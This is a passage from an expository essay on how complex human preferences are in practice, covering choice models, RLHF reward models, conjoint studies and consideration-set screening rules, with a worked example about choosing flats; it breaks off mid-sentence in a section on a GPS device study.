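# How complex human preferences are in practice, and what that implies for learning them

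## What it means for a preference to be simple or complex

A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another. Economists, psychologists and market researchers have modelled preferences mathematically for about a century, mostly to predict what people will buy or how they will travel. More recently, AI developers have adopted the same models to train systems whose answers people like. Both groups have to decide how complex a preference their models can represent. A model with three parameters is easy to fit but may miss much of what a person cares about, while one with a million can match every past choice and still fail to predict the next.

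Small models often predict people's choices well. Researchers find this in conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between invented products, and in work on heuristics, which are decision rules that ignore some of the available information. It is less clear whether this success shows that people's preferences are simple, or only that the task, the data or the model is.

### A choice between two flats

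A tenant has to choose between two flats. Flat A costs £900 a month, is 40 minutes from her office and gets good daylight. Flat B costs £1,000 a month, is 20 minutes away and is dim. Rent, commute and light are attributes, the properties on which the options differ, and the options together form her choice set. According to Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a standard econometrics textbook, the options in a choice set must be mutually exclusive, cover everything the person could do, and be finite in number. So if the tenant could also stay where she is, her present flat belongs in the set.

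Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option. In the simplest model, each level of each attribute adds a fixed amount, called its partworth, and the utility of a flat is the sum. Suppose £100 off the rent adds 1.0, 20 minutes off the commute adds 1.2, and good light adds 0.7. Flat A, with the lower rent and good light, scores 1.7, and flat B, with the shorter commute, scores 1.2. Because the model is additive, strength on one attribute can offset weakness on another. Flat B's shorter commute outweighs its higher rent, but not the higher rent and poorer light together. As Train points out, utility has no natural level or scale, and adding ten to both scores would not change the choice.

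Among many tenants with these same partworths, some would still take flat B. According to Train, causes fully determine every choice, but a researcher observes only some of those causes. Perhaps a friend lives near flat B, or the street outside flat A was noisy on the day of the viewing. The researcher treats the unobserved causes as a random term added to the observed utility. Economists call this a random utility model. So "noise" in a choice model is partly the researcher's ignorance, and doesn't necessarily mean that the tenant is inconsistent.

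With a convenient assumption about the shape of that randomness, the chance that she prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

where u is utility. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo documented it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). Only the gap between the two utilities enters the formula. The tenant's gap is 0.5, which gives flat A a 62% chance. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula also puts a ceiling on prediction: on this pair of flats, even someone who knew her partworths perfectly would guess right only 62% of the time.

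### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number. Developers fit it by maximizing the average log probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the answers people chose, which trains it to score chosen answers above rejected ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a reward model built this way from a language model with 72 billion parameters, after a single pass through the comparisons. In the last step, the language model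 writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. The score is a stand-in for what people want, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley–Terry model "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

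A reward model with billions of parameters is flexible in some respects, but it still assigns each answer one number, regardless of who is judging or what the alternative is. Explaining how such a model is both flexible and limited requires distinguishing several meanings of "complexity".

### Five senses of complexity

One measure of a preference's complexity is the number of attributes that carry weight. A listing may give forty facts about a flat while the tenant responds to only three. These attributes are hard to count because their weight depends on the options available. If every flat on her list costs £950, rent cannot affect her choice, however short of money she is. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* states the general principle that, other things being equal, an attribute should have more weight the more widely the available options vary on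 it.

Preferences also differ in whether their attributes add or interact. Suppose the tenant works from home when her office is far away. Good light might then be worth £70 a month to her in a flat 40 minutes out, but only £10 in a flat 20 minutes out, where she would only be home after dark. She prefers more light in either case, but how much she would pay for it depends on the commute. An additive model is exact only if this never happens. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) calls this condition mutual preferential independence, and explains that what a buyer would pay for one attribute cannot depend on the levels of the others. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) calls preferential independence a strong condition that real preferences do not always meet. Without it, any group of two or more attributes may have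 its own interaction. Three attributes allow four such groups, ten allow 1,013, and twenty allow more than a million. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) warns that capturing the interactions may take exponentially many constants.

Interactions link attributes of the same flat, while context effects come from the other options, the way someone puts the question, or the situation. If flat C becomes available at £1,400, flat B's £1,000 may start to look reasonable, and the tenant may switch from A to B without learning anything new about either. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger choice sets rules this out because it keeps the odds between A and B the same whatever else is on offer, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *DeepHalo* (2026) shows what a model has to add to each option's own utility to drop that restriction: an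 adjustment for every other option present, then one for every pair of others, and so on upwards. Without context effects, ten flats need nine numbers, because only differences in utility count. If each flat can shift the appeal of each other flat, the count rises to 89, by a formula in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019), and effects of pairs and triples raise it much further. Some context is not recorded in the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is not among the reward model's inputs, such as the weather on the day the tenant saw flat B.

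The complexity of a population's preferences depends on how many numbers are needed to describe the differences between people. Suppose a thousand tenants each put weights on ten attributes. If the tenants who mind a long commute most are always the ones who mind the rent least, and everyone agrees on the other eight attributes, then one number per person, for where they stand between time and money, describes all their differences. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies this idea to reward models, writing each person's preference as a weighted sum of fixed directions. There are as many directions as the underlying language model has numbers to represent a text, 2,048 in one case and 4,096 in another. A modeller may need very few of them to tell people apart, even when each person's preference is intricate, because everyone may share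 the same intricacies.

Finally, a preference can be called complex if the shortest description of its rule is long. "Take the cheapest flat within half an hour of work" fits on one line, while a list of forty partworths takes forty. Computer scientists formalize this as the length of the shortest program that would produce the same choices. The length depends on the vocabulary available. For example, "a flat my mother would like" is a short rule for someone who knows the mother, but anyone else would need a longer description of her tastes.

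A preference can be simple in one of these senses and complex in another. A tenant who always takes the middle-priced flat follows a short rule that uses one attribute, but her choice depends entirely on context. Offered flats at £900, £1,000 and £1,400, she takes the £1,000 one, but if the third flat costs £800 instead, she takes the £900 one. No fixed utility for each flat can reproduce both choices. A tenant with forty partworths has a preference that takes long to describe but involves no interactions or context effects. Someone who accepts a flat only if it meets all of ten requirements follows a short rule, but every attribute interacts with every other, because one failure makes the rest irrelevant. Decision researchers call such a rule noncompensatory, since nothing makes up for a failure.

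### Effective dimension

Researchers need a count to compare how complex preferences are. Effective dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to predict choices to a given accuracy on a given set of choices. It has no definite value unless both the accuracy and the set of choices are specified.

A preference's effective dimension rises with the accuracy required. Suppose that, across the flats in a city, rent accounts for 80% of the variation in a tenant's utility, commute for 17% and light for 3%. Her effective dimension is one if 80% is good enough, two at 95% and three at 99%, although her preferences are the same. The concept comes from numerical analysis, where the usual standard is 99% of the variance. Owen (2017), in *Effective dimension of weighted Sobolev spaces*, calls that figure arbitrary and sets out two versions of the concept. In the first, a function has low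 dimension if only its first few variables matter. In the second, it has low dimension if only interactions among small groups of variables matter, however many variables there are. A preference over forty attributes whose effects simply add up has a high dimension in the first version and a dimension of one in the second.

Accuracy measured by correct guesses also depends on which flats are compared. If the rents in most pairs differ by several hundred pounds, rent alone will predict nearly every choice, and the tenant's feelings about light will show only in the few pairs with similar rents.

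The set of choices matters even more. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, use an average version of the count. They split the variation in a function into parts due to single variables, pairs, triples and so on, then average the group sizes, weighting each size by its share of the variation. The result, called the mean dimension, is 1 for an additive function and 10 for a pure interaction of ten variables. Suppose a share p of the flats in the tenant's city meets each of her ten requirements, independently of the others. Hoyt and Owen's general formula for products then gives her rule a mean dimension of 10(1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰). This is 1.05 if 99% of flats meet each requirement, 5.0 if half do, and 9.0 if one in ten does.

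She follows the same rule in all three cities. In the first, about one flat in ten fails a requirement, but only about one in 230 fails two or more, and the interactions show up only in those flats. An additive model that subtracts a fixed penalty for each failure would describe her preferences almost perfectly there. It would go wrong in a city where most flats fail several requirements, because one failure is enough for her to rule a flat out and further failures make no difference.

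Machine learning researchers call new choices in-distribution if they come from the same source as the choices used for fitting, and out of distribution if the options or circumstances differ systematically. Researchers usually test a choice model on hold-out data, which are choices they leave out of the fitting and then try to predict. These are normally a random share of the same data set, so they are in-distribution, and a good score on them is evidence about a preference on that kind of choice. The tenant's additive model would pass such a test in the first city, but that would be little evidence of how well it predicts the tenant's choices in the third.

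### Two readings of the same success

If small models predict familiar choices well, one explanation is that people's preferences are simple: people care about few things and combine them in a straightforward way, so small models are nearly right. A rival explanation is that preferences are full of interactions, exceptions and context effects, but familiar choices rarely involve them because the options in shops, surveys and housing markets vary in only a few common ways.

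Modellers sometimes use both explanations at once. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) leaves out the more elaborate context effects because they "would not be visible in choice datasets", which rarely include every possible choice set, and because few of them are likely to exist. Either reason may justify the smaller model for the data at hand, but only the second gives any reason to trust the model elsewhere, because it is a claim about people rather than about the data.

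More data of the same kind may not settle whether a preference is simple or complex, because different utilities can fit the same set of comparisons. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, lists this in its glossary as the Rashomon effect. If the central flats in a city are always the expensive ones, no number of choices among the city's flats will show how much a tenant would pay for a shorter commute when its price is out of line with the rest of the market. Two utilities that fit the tenant's past choices can make the same predictions for familiar choices and different predictions for unfamiliar ones.

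A reward model routinely has to score unfamiliar answers. Training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly, and these can differ from the ones people compared, as *From Approximation to Emergence* also notes. If preferences are simple and the reward model has captured them, its scores should remain a fair guide to the new answers. If preferences are complex in ways the original comparisons didn't show, the scores may be least reliable on the answers that training has made most common.

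## How many attributes matter in conjoint studies

Much of the evidence that people care about only a few things comes from conjoint analysis. Market researchers have used it since the early 1970s, and political scientists and health economists later adopted it. Participants rate hypothetical products or choose between them, and researchers estimate from the answers how much each attribute matters. The number of attributes that matter in a study depends partly on the researcher's decisions.

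### A small study from start to finish

The researcher first picks the attributes and their levels. For the tenant's flats, these could be rent (£900 or £1,000), commute (20 or 40 minutes) and light (good or dim). Three attributes with two levels each give eight possible flats, and seven would give 128, which is more than most people would be willing to rate. Researchers therefore show a small selection in which the attributes are uncorrelated, called an orthogonal design. Here four flats are enough:

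| Flat | Rent | Commute | Light | Tenant's rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £900 | 20 min | good | 88 |
| 2 | £900 | 40 min | dim | 50 |
| 3 | £1,000 | 20 min | dim | 54 |
| 4 | £1,000 | 40 min | good | 44 |

Each rent appears once with each commute and once with each kind of light, and the same goes for commute and light. The researcher then fits an additive model to the ratings:

rating of flat j = b + β₁(rent of j) + β₂(commute of j) + β₃(light of j) + error

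where b is a baseline and each β is a partworth. The usual method is least squares, which picks the partworths that make the squared errors as small as possible. In an orthogonal design, this comes down to comparing averages. The two cheaper flats average 69 and the two dearer ones 49, so £100 off the rent is worth 20 points. By the same arithmetic, the shorter commute is worth 24 points and good light 14.

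Many studies ask for choices instead. The chance of choosing flat j is exp(u(j)) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all the flats on offer, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two. The researcher finds the partworths that make the observed choices most probable. One person rarely makes enough choices to estimate their own partworths reliably, so researchers often estimate everyone's together and shift each person's estimates towards the group's.

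An attribute's importance is the gap between its best and worst partworths, divided by the sum of these gaps across all attributes. The tenant's gaps sum to 58, so commute has an importance of 41%, rent 34% and light 24%. Finally, the researcher tests the model on hold-out data, usually a few extra ratings or choices from the same questionnaire.

With only four flats, the additive model fits any ratings perfectly, because it has four numbers to adjust. Suppose another tenant doesn't care about light, but values £100 off the rent at 34 points near work and only 6 points far from it. She would give the same four ratings, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that she wants good light and that her preferences are additive. Showing both tenants all eight flats would reveal the difference between them. Larger studies use more profiles but still show only a small fraction of the possible combinations,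 and usually rely on most interactions being small.

### Turning importance into a count

Importance shares can be converted into an effective number of attributes:

N = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_K²)

where s₁ to s_K are the shares of the K attributes. If all K attributes are equally important, N equals K, and if one attribute has all the importance, N is 1. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament without giving tiny parties the same standing as large ones.

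A hypothetical study has seven attributes with importance shares of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The squares of the shares sum to 0.318, so the effective number of attributes is about 3.1. The four least important attributes together have a tenth of the total importance. If each attribute has two levels, and the levels are equally common and uncorrelated, those four account for less than 1% of the variation in utility, because variation depends on the squares. By the 99% standard from numerical analysis, this preference has an effective dimension of three. But one in eight random pairs of options will match on all three leading attributes, and the choice between them will then depend on the other four.

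The effective number also depends on the levels the researcher picked. The tenant's effective number is 2.9 out of three. If the researcher had used rents of £900 and £1,200, and each £100 still mattered equally to her, rent's share would rise to 61% and her effective number would fall to 2.2. Her preferences would look simpler, though they hadn't changed, because the range of rents was wider.

### Two or three attributes out of seven

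The best-known estimate of how many attributes matter to one person comes from Joel Huber's review *What We Have Learned from 20 Years of Conjoint Research* (1997). It reports that a typical study has about seven attributes, of which only two or three are statistically significant for any one participant. Huber thought this was partly because people simplify when they face one table of product features after another, and he argued that they simplify in much the same way when they shop. If so, the simplification helps a company predict sales, but it is less helpful for learning what people would care about if they had more time or were choosing something new.

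The weights also depend on how researchers ask. People tend to put more weight on the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they rate them. If the top attribute in the seven-attribute example gained a quarter more weight, the effective number of attributes would fall only from 3.1 to about 2.9. The number may therefore change little while the weights shift. Even if two or three attributes dominate throughout, their relative weights may not carry over to another setting.

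A non-significant partworth is weak evidence that a participant doesn't care about an attribute, because questionnaires are short. *Number of Attributes/Levels/Tasks in CBC*, a guide from the conjoint software company Sawtooth Software, recommends about 8 to 15 choice tasks for an interview on a computer or on paper.

Suppose someone gives seven attributes exactly equal weight and rates 16 flats from an orthogonal design with two levels per attribute. Moving any attribute from its worse level to its better one raises her rating by 0.9 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the attributes together explain nearly 60% of the variation in her ratings. The standard error of each estimated effect is half the standard deviation of the noise. With only 16 ratings and eight numbers to estimate, an effect has to be 2.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. Each attribute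 has about a 35% chance of reaching that threshold, so on average about 2.5 of the seven will be significant. That matches Huber's figure, even though all seven attributes matter equally to her.

Huber's participants may have been like the woman with seven equal weights, or they may have truly cared about only two or three attributes. Both cases would produce similar results, and a count of significant partworths can't separate them. Noise also distorts the effective number. In the same 16-flat study, the woman would typically get an estimate between five and six. Someone with equally consistent ratings who cared about a single attribute would get about three, because noise gives the other six some apparent importance.

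Pooling thousands of participants gives much more precise estimates, but they describe an average. If half the participants want a high floor and half want a low one, the average effect of floor is zero even if everyone cares about it.

### Attributes that people ignore

Some participants may ignore an attribute altogether, which choice modellers call attribute non-attendance. In *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) cite one analysis implying that 90% of participants ignored cost and another with an estimate of 61%.

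Both figures come from latent class models, which sort people into groups according to their choices. In the standard version, an attribute's weight is zero for people who ignore it and the same nonzero value for everyone who attends to it. Seven attributes give 128 (2⁷) groups, one for each combination of attended and ignored attributes. Researchers then treat the estimated share of people with a zero weight on an attribute as its rate of non-attendance.

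Hess and colleagues objected that such a model has no suitable group for people who care only a little about an attribute. If most tenants value good light at around £70 a month and some value it at £5, the second group fits better at zero than at £70, so the model counts them as ignoring light. In three data sets, Hess and colleagues estimated both weights instead of fixing one at zero. This model fitted better, and for most attributes both estimated weights differed from zero. When they kept the zero group but let everyone else's weights vary continuously, estimated non-attendance fell substantially, in some cases to zero. They acknowledged that a model without a zero group can make the opposite error, mistaking people who ignore an attribute for people who care slightly.

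Some studies that allow for such differences still find non-attendance. *When Zeros Count* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz, 2023) compared five models across ten applications and found non-attendance in all ten, even where the choice was simple or the financial risk was high. So some people probably do ignore attributes, but a rate like 90% may be due more to the model than to the participants.

People also ignore attributes for different reasons. *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* reports that some participants said they ignored an attribute because it didn't affect how much they valued an option. Heidenreich, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *Decision heuristic or preference?*, note that most studies treat non-attendance as a shortcut that reveals nothing about preferences. A tenant who ignores light because she works nights has a simpler preference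 than most. If she ignores it because she is on her twelfth table of flats and wants to finish, she may still care a good deal about light when she signs a lease.

Eye-tracking shows more directly what people take in. In 2019, 122 people at Duke University chose between invented presidential candidates while a device recorded where they looked. With two candidates and five attributes, they looked at 71% of the cells in the table. With three candidates and eleven attributes, they looked at only 45%, but because the table was larger, this was about 15 cells instead of seven. The influence of most attributes changed little between the two designs. Participants tended to look more at the attributes that affected their choices, but when attributes were ranked by attention and by influence, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32 for a typical person.

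The number of options may also matter. *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* reports two eye-tracking experiments in the United States, with 109 and 117 participants. Adding options significantly increased the number of attributes participants ignored, and they sometimes ignored whole options too. This could happen if people use a screening rule, discarding some options based on one or two attributes before comparing those that remain.

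*Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that participants use up to 20% more of the information on attributes when they have a reason to answer truthfully, such as a chance of receiving what they choose. According to the review, people can also look at something without noticing it, so eye-tracking may overstate how much information enters a choice. Even so, the 20% figure suggests that some of the simplicity in hypothetical surveys comes from participants having little at stake.

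### What happens when researchers add attributes

Sawtooth Software advises against showing more than about eight attributes, because participants may become confused and answer superficially. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Beyond the breaking point?* by adding attributes to two conjoint studies, one about candidates for the US Senate and one about hotel rooms.

A simple comparison of short and long attribute lists would be hard to interpret, because adding an attribute can change what another one means. If a table leaves out a candidate's position on same-sex marriage, voters may guess it from the candidate's party, so the measured effect of party includes their views on marriage. Bansak and colleagues call this masking. In their additive model, its size is the effect of the missing attribute multiplied by how strongly people think the visible attribute predicts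 it. Suppose the tenant values a quiet street at 30 points and believes that a flat costing £100 less is 20 percentage points less likely to be on one. A study that leaves out noise will understate the value of £100 off the rent by 6 points. Masking can also inflate an effect, when a single influential attribute stands in for several things people care about.

To avoid masking, Bansak and colleagues first looked for filler attributes that people could not guess from the four core attributes. For the Senate study, they gave 2,489 people a candidate's party, age and positions on health care and same-sex marriage, then asked them to guess other facts, such as the candidate's elementary school or favourite highway. Five of the sixteen fillers met the criterion. They then had roughly 4,100 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, make 15 choices each, with 0 to 35 fillers mixed in with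 the core attributes. For the longest lists, they added untested fillers that they expected to be unrelated to the core attributes.

Participants were evidently good at finding the four useful attributes among dozens of fillers. Belonging to the participant's own party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 19.8 percentage points without fillers, averaged over the other attributes, and by at least 14.7 points with up to 35 fillers. Sharing the participant's position on same-sex marriage raised it by 22.8 points without fillers and by at least 19.0 with them. In a second sample of 2,786 people from a commercial survey panel, the same-sex marriage effect fell more, from 19.0 points without fillers to 12.2 with 35.

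The hotel study is a harder test because its fillers, such as the material of the pillows, could plausibly affect the choice. After a similar first stage with 3,291 people, the researchers kept 18 of 38 possible fillers. They then asked 3,307 people to choose between rooms described by the four core attributes and up to 18 fillers.

| Core attribute | Effect with no fillers | Effect with 18 fillers |
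|---|---|---|
| Ocean view rather than mountain view | +17.5 points | +8.2 points |
| King bed and small couch rather than queen bed and large couch | +9.8 points | +3.7 points |
| Paid fast internet rather than free standard internet | −30.3 points | −13.1 points |

All three effects fell by more than half, but at similar rates, so the ranking of the core attributes stayed the same. With six fillers, the effects kept at least two-thirds of their original size. Bansak and colleagues concluded that researchers can safely use more attributes than they usually do, at least with participants like these.

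Bansak and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to participants making less effort. Another possibility is that participants were weighing the pillows and other extras. In a forced choice, each additional attribute that matters reduces the others' influence on the outcome, even if the underlying weights stay the same. The declines were similar when people rated each room separately, which is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. If the extras did affect choices, a study with only the four core attributes would have missed their effect.

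An earlier study, *A Comparison of Conjoint Methods When There Are Many Attributes* (Pullman, Dodson and Moore, 1999), compared how well long and short attribute lists predicted choices. It described national parks by 17 attributes with 56 levels in total. Some participants evaluated parks described on all 17 attributes, while others saw only the eight they had said were most important to them. The model based on all 17 predicted best, and the eight-attribute model came second. The nine omitted attributes may have mattered, or participants may have picked the wrong eight. Pullman and colleagues favoured the second explanation, since people seemed unable to report accurately how important each of so many attributes was.

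### What a study leaves out

A conjoint study can measure only the attributes its researchers choose in advance. They often choose them with a particular product in mind, and software guidance encourages them to keep the list short. Finding that two or three of seven attributes matter is therefore little evidence about the many attributes the study left out.

Some of those attributes are missing because they hardly ever vary. A study of flats is unlikely to mention running water, a lock on the front door or a landlord who respects the lease. Participants assume that every flat has them, so these attributes don't affect any choice in the study and receive no partworth. Yet they are among people's strongest housing preferences, since most tenants would turn down an otherwise excellent flat that lacked any one of them. A conjoint study could estimate these preferences only by including unrealistic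 flats that lack some of these attributes.

Jelnov (2019), in *Comparison Dimensions and Similarity*, avoided a fixed list of attributes by asking people to judge similarity. In a laboratory in Germany, 136 students saw pictures of seven fruits and repeatedly chose which of two pairs was more alike, until their answers ranked all 21 pairs. A computer then looked for the smallest number of dimensions in which it could plot the fruits so that more similar pairs were always closer together. The answers of someone who judged the fruits only by size would fit in one dimension, and seven objects never need more than five.

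Participants' judgements needed 3.45 dimensions on average, compared with 3.92 for random rankings, so they were only slightly simpler than chance. Almost all participants needed three or four dimensions, and only two participants needed just two. Jelnov's count is higher than Huber's partly because Jelnov's method requires a perfect fit, so a few careless answers can add a dimension, whereas Huber's count leaves out any partworth that is lost in noise. The two studies also measure different things, since a person may notice that fruits differ in colour, size, sweetness and texture but still choose by sweetness alone.

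### Predicting real choices

Hold-out questions test whether a model can predict more answers to the same survey. Predicting what people do outside the survey is a tougher test. Health researchers, who call choice-based conjoint studies discrete choice experiments, have collected the most systematic evidence on this. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) found 14 studies that compared predictions with real decisions, and pooled ten of them.

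Among people who took up the health product or service, the models correctly predicted the choices of 89% (95% confidence interval 77 to 95%). Among those who declined it, they correctly predicted only 52% (32 to 72%). The results varied widely between studies. How useful such predictions are depends on how many people accept. If half of them do, the pooled rates imply that about 70% of predictions are right, compared with 50% for guessing that everyone will accept. If 80% accept, about 82% of predictions are right, compared with 80% for the same guess.

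Models seem to predict choices better when they allow for differences between people. Zhang and colleagues found that studies were better at predicting who would decline when they ran in clinical settings and used a model that allowed for these differences. The researcher Esther de Bekker-Grob makes a similar point in *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), a press release from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. She says her team's experiments could predict choices that mimicked real decisions if the model allowed people to differ both in what they wanted and in how consistently they chose. Sex, skill with numbers, decision-making style, attitude to the treatment and experience with it explained part of these differences.

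These studies are reasonable evidence that survey answers reflect something people act on, particularly when people accept what is offered. The studies are weaker evidence of how many attributes matter. Whether someone accepts a vaccine may depend mostly on their general attitude to vaccines, so a model that captured this attitude could predict acceptance well even if its weights on cost, side effects and waiting time were badly wrong. Those weights would matter more for predicting how the same person would respond if the vaccine changed.

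## How people screen options before they choose

A conjoint question usually shows a few products at a time, but a tenant who opens a property website may find 300 flats. She will probably rule out most of them on one or two facts, then compare the rent, commute and light of the handful that remain. Marketing researchers call that handful her consideration set. People ignore any option outside it, according to the definition in Dean's lecture slides *Bounded Rationality I* (2022). *Consider or Choose?* (2023) notes that psychologists have doubted whether people can consistently evaluate every product on offer.

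If the tenant chooses in two stages, her chance of taking flat A is

P(A) = Σ P(C) × P(A | C)

where the sum runs over every set C that contains A, P(C) is the chance that C is her consideration set, and P(A | C) is the chance that she picks A from it. The two stages may follow different rules. She may screen on rent alone and then weigh ten attributes, so rent could dominate her choices even though she cares about much else.

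### How much the consideration set explains

*An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) lists how many brands shoppers typically consider for dozens of products. On average, they considered 2.2 air fresheners, 3.3 brands of peanut butter, 4.8 laundry detergents and 6.1 shampoos, in categories with 6 to 47 brands on sale.

Knowing someone's set therefore narrows down her choice a great deal. Hauser (1978), in *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models*, proposed measuring this with entropy, the uncertainty about a choice before one sees it. A choice among 32 equally likely deodorants has five bits of entropy, because it takes five yes-or-no answers to single one out. If a shopper is considering only four of them, all equally likely, two bits remain, so knowing her set removes three. Suppose a model of her preferences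 then removes another 0.85. The set accounts for 78% of the 3.85 bits removed, and the preference model for 22%.

The deodorant figures are invented, but Hauser found the same split in real data, as Hauser and Wernerfelt report. Later papers round the 78% to 80%. This is a share of only the uncertainty that the two steps together could explain, and it depends on the order in which they are credited. Hauser first measured how much the set explained, assuming that people were equally likely to choose any product in it, and then credited the preference model with only what it added. Since people mostly consider products they like, much of the 78% may come from preferences that had already shaped the set. The estimate shows that knowing the set greatly improves forecasts, but not that preferences matter little.

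### When to stop adding options

Small sets can be a sensible response to the cost of looking. In Hauser and Wernerfelt's account, a person adds another option only if the expected improvement in her best option exceeds the cost of considering it:

E[max(u₁, …, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > d

Here the u's are the utilities of the options, E is an average over her uncertainty about them, and d is the utility she loses by considering one more option.

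Suppose several flats look equally good on paper, but their true value to a tenant is normally distributed with a standard deviation of £100 a month. Viewing two flats instead of one raises the expected value of the better one by £56 a month. A third flat adds £28, a fourth £18 and a fifth £13. If each viewing takes time and effort that she values at £15 a month over the lease, she should view four. If the standard deviation were £200, she should view seven, even though her tastes would be the same. The number of flats she should view depends on how much they differ and how hard they are to inspect, as well as on what she wants.

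When people buy something repeatedly, they may include an option in the set they consider even if it isn't good on average. Hauser and Wernerfelt's example is retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin. A host might keep a bottle for Greek guests and hardly ever drink it otherwise. If we had only a record of her ordinary dinners, we might conclude that she dislikes it.

The evidence for this account is indirect. With two adjustable numbers per category, the model reproduced how set sizes varied among shoppers in four categories, including deodorant and plastic wrap, but it failed the same statistical test in some larger samples. Hauser and Wernerfelt acknowledged that other theories might fit their data as well. They assumed only that shoppers' habits lead to roughly the same result as calculating expected maxima would.

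### Four kinds of screening rule

The screen itself has to be quick to keep the effort of choosing low. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) reviews the rules researchers have proposed, most of which are noncompensatory.

| Rule | An option passes if | The tenant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | it is acceptable on every attribute | under £1,000, within 30 minutes of work, and light |
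| Disjunctive | it is acceptable on at least one attribute | under £700, or within five minutes of work |
| Subset-conjunctive | it is acceptable on at least S attributes | any two of: under £1,000, within 30 minutes of work, light |
| Disjunction of conjunctions | it fits at least one complete pattern | cheap and near work, or with a garden and a spare room |

A subset-conjunctive rule accepts an option that is satisfactory on at least S attributes, so it is disjunctive when S is one and conjunctive when S is the total number of attributes. A disjunction of conjunctions can express any of these rules. Lexicographic rules rank options on the most important attribute and use the next most important only to break ties. A researcher who sees only which options passed can't distinguish them from conjunctive rules.

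The last rule in the table came from interviews. Dzyabura's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Modeling and Measurement of Consumers' Decision Strategies* (2012), describes how 38 car buyers went through 100 real cars and said which they would consider. Independent judges classified 76% of the buyers as using noncompensatory rules. For some buyers, a car could pass in more than one way. One participant would consider a car with good styling, a roomy interior and excellent mileage, but would also consider a "hotrod", which usually has neither the room nor the mileage.

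No additive model with a pass mark can reproduce the tenant's version of such a rule, because the attributes interact. Of four flats with two advantages each, she accepts the one that is cheap and near work, and the one with a garden and a spare room. She rejects the one that is cheap and has a garden, and the one that is near work and has a spare room. Each pair of flats has the same four advantages in total, so an additive model gives both pairs the same total utility, whatever its partworths. But to reproduce her choices, the model would have to give the accepted pair a total of at least twice the pass mark and the rejected pair a total below that.

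A screening rule can also differ from the preference behind it. In *A marketing science perspective on recognition-based heuristics (and the fast-and-frugal paradigm)*, Hauser (2011) describes a car buyer who would happily take a luxury car for $10,000 but skips cars below a certain price because they rarely have the features she wants. Similarly, the tenant might skip flats under £600 because in her city they tend to be damp. A learner that mistook this rule for a preference would conclude that she dislikes low rents. It would predict her choices correctly until someone showed her a good flat for £550.

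### The GPS study

Hauser, Toubia and colleagues compared these rules in a 2010 study of handheld GPS devices, which is also the first chapter of Dzyabura's thesis. They described 32 devices by 16 features with two levels each, such as the brand (Garmin or Magellan) and whether the display was extra bright. As in the four-flat example of a conjoint study, the features were uncorrelated by design. Participants could consider as many of the devices as they liked. After an unrelated task to clear their memories, they did the same for 32 different devices. The researchers fitted each model to the first set of answers and tested it on the second.

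They fitted disjunctions of conjunctions by two methods and compared them with ten benchmarks. The benchmarks were five kinds of rule (additive, additive with a cap on how unequal the importances could be, conjunctive, disjunctive and subset-conjunctive), each fitted by both Bayesian statistics and machine learning.

The short logical rules predicted about 82% of the new decisions correctly, compared with 80.6% for the best additive model. But a high hit rate is easy to reach here because people reject most products. In one version of the task, people considered an average of 7.8 devices out of 32, so predicting that they would reject every device would be right 76% of the time. The researchers therefore also measured how much information the predictions gave about which devices people would consider. Predicting the same answer for every device scores zero on this measure, while the logical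 rules scored 32 to 35% and the best additive model 23%.

One pattern, a short conjunction, was enough to describe about 93% of participants. This is partly because the method favoured simple rules. Without such a limit, a disjunction of conjunctions could fit any set of answers by listing each accepted device as its own pattern. According to Hauser, forcing the rules to be simple also made predictions much more accurate.

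In a study of mobile phones that Hauser and colleagues review, additive models predicted as well as noncompensatory rules three weeks later. The gap between the two in the GPS study is probably larger than usual, because its designers chose a setting to favour noncompensatory rules.

### How short is a short rule?

The GPS rules are simple in the sense of having short descriptions, and here it is possible to count. A pattern can specify one to four of the 16 features and, for each, which of the two levels it requires. The number of possible patterns is

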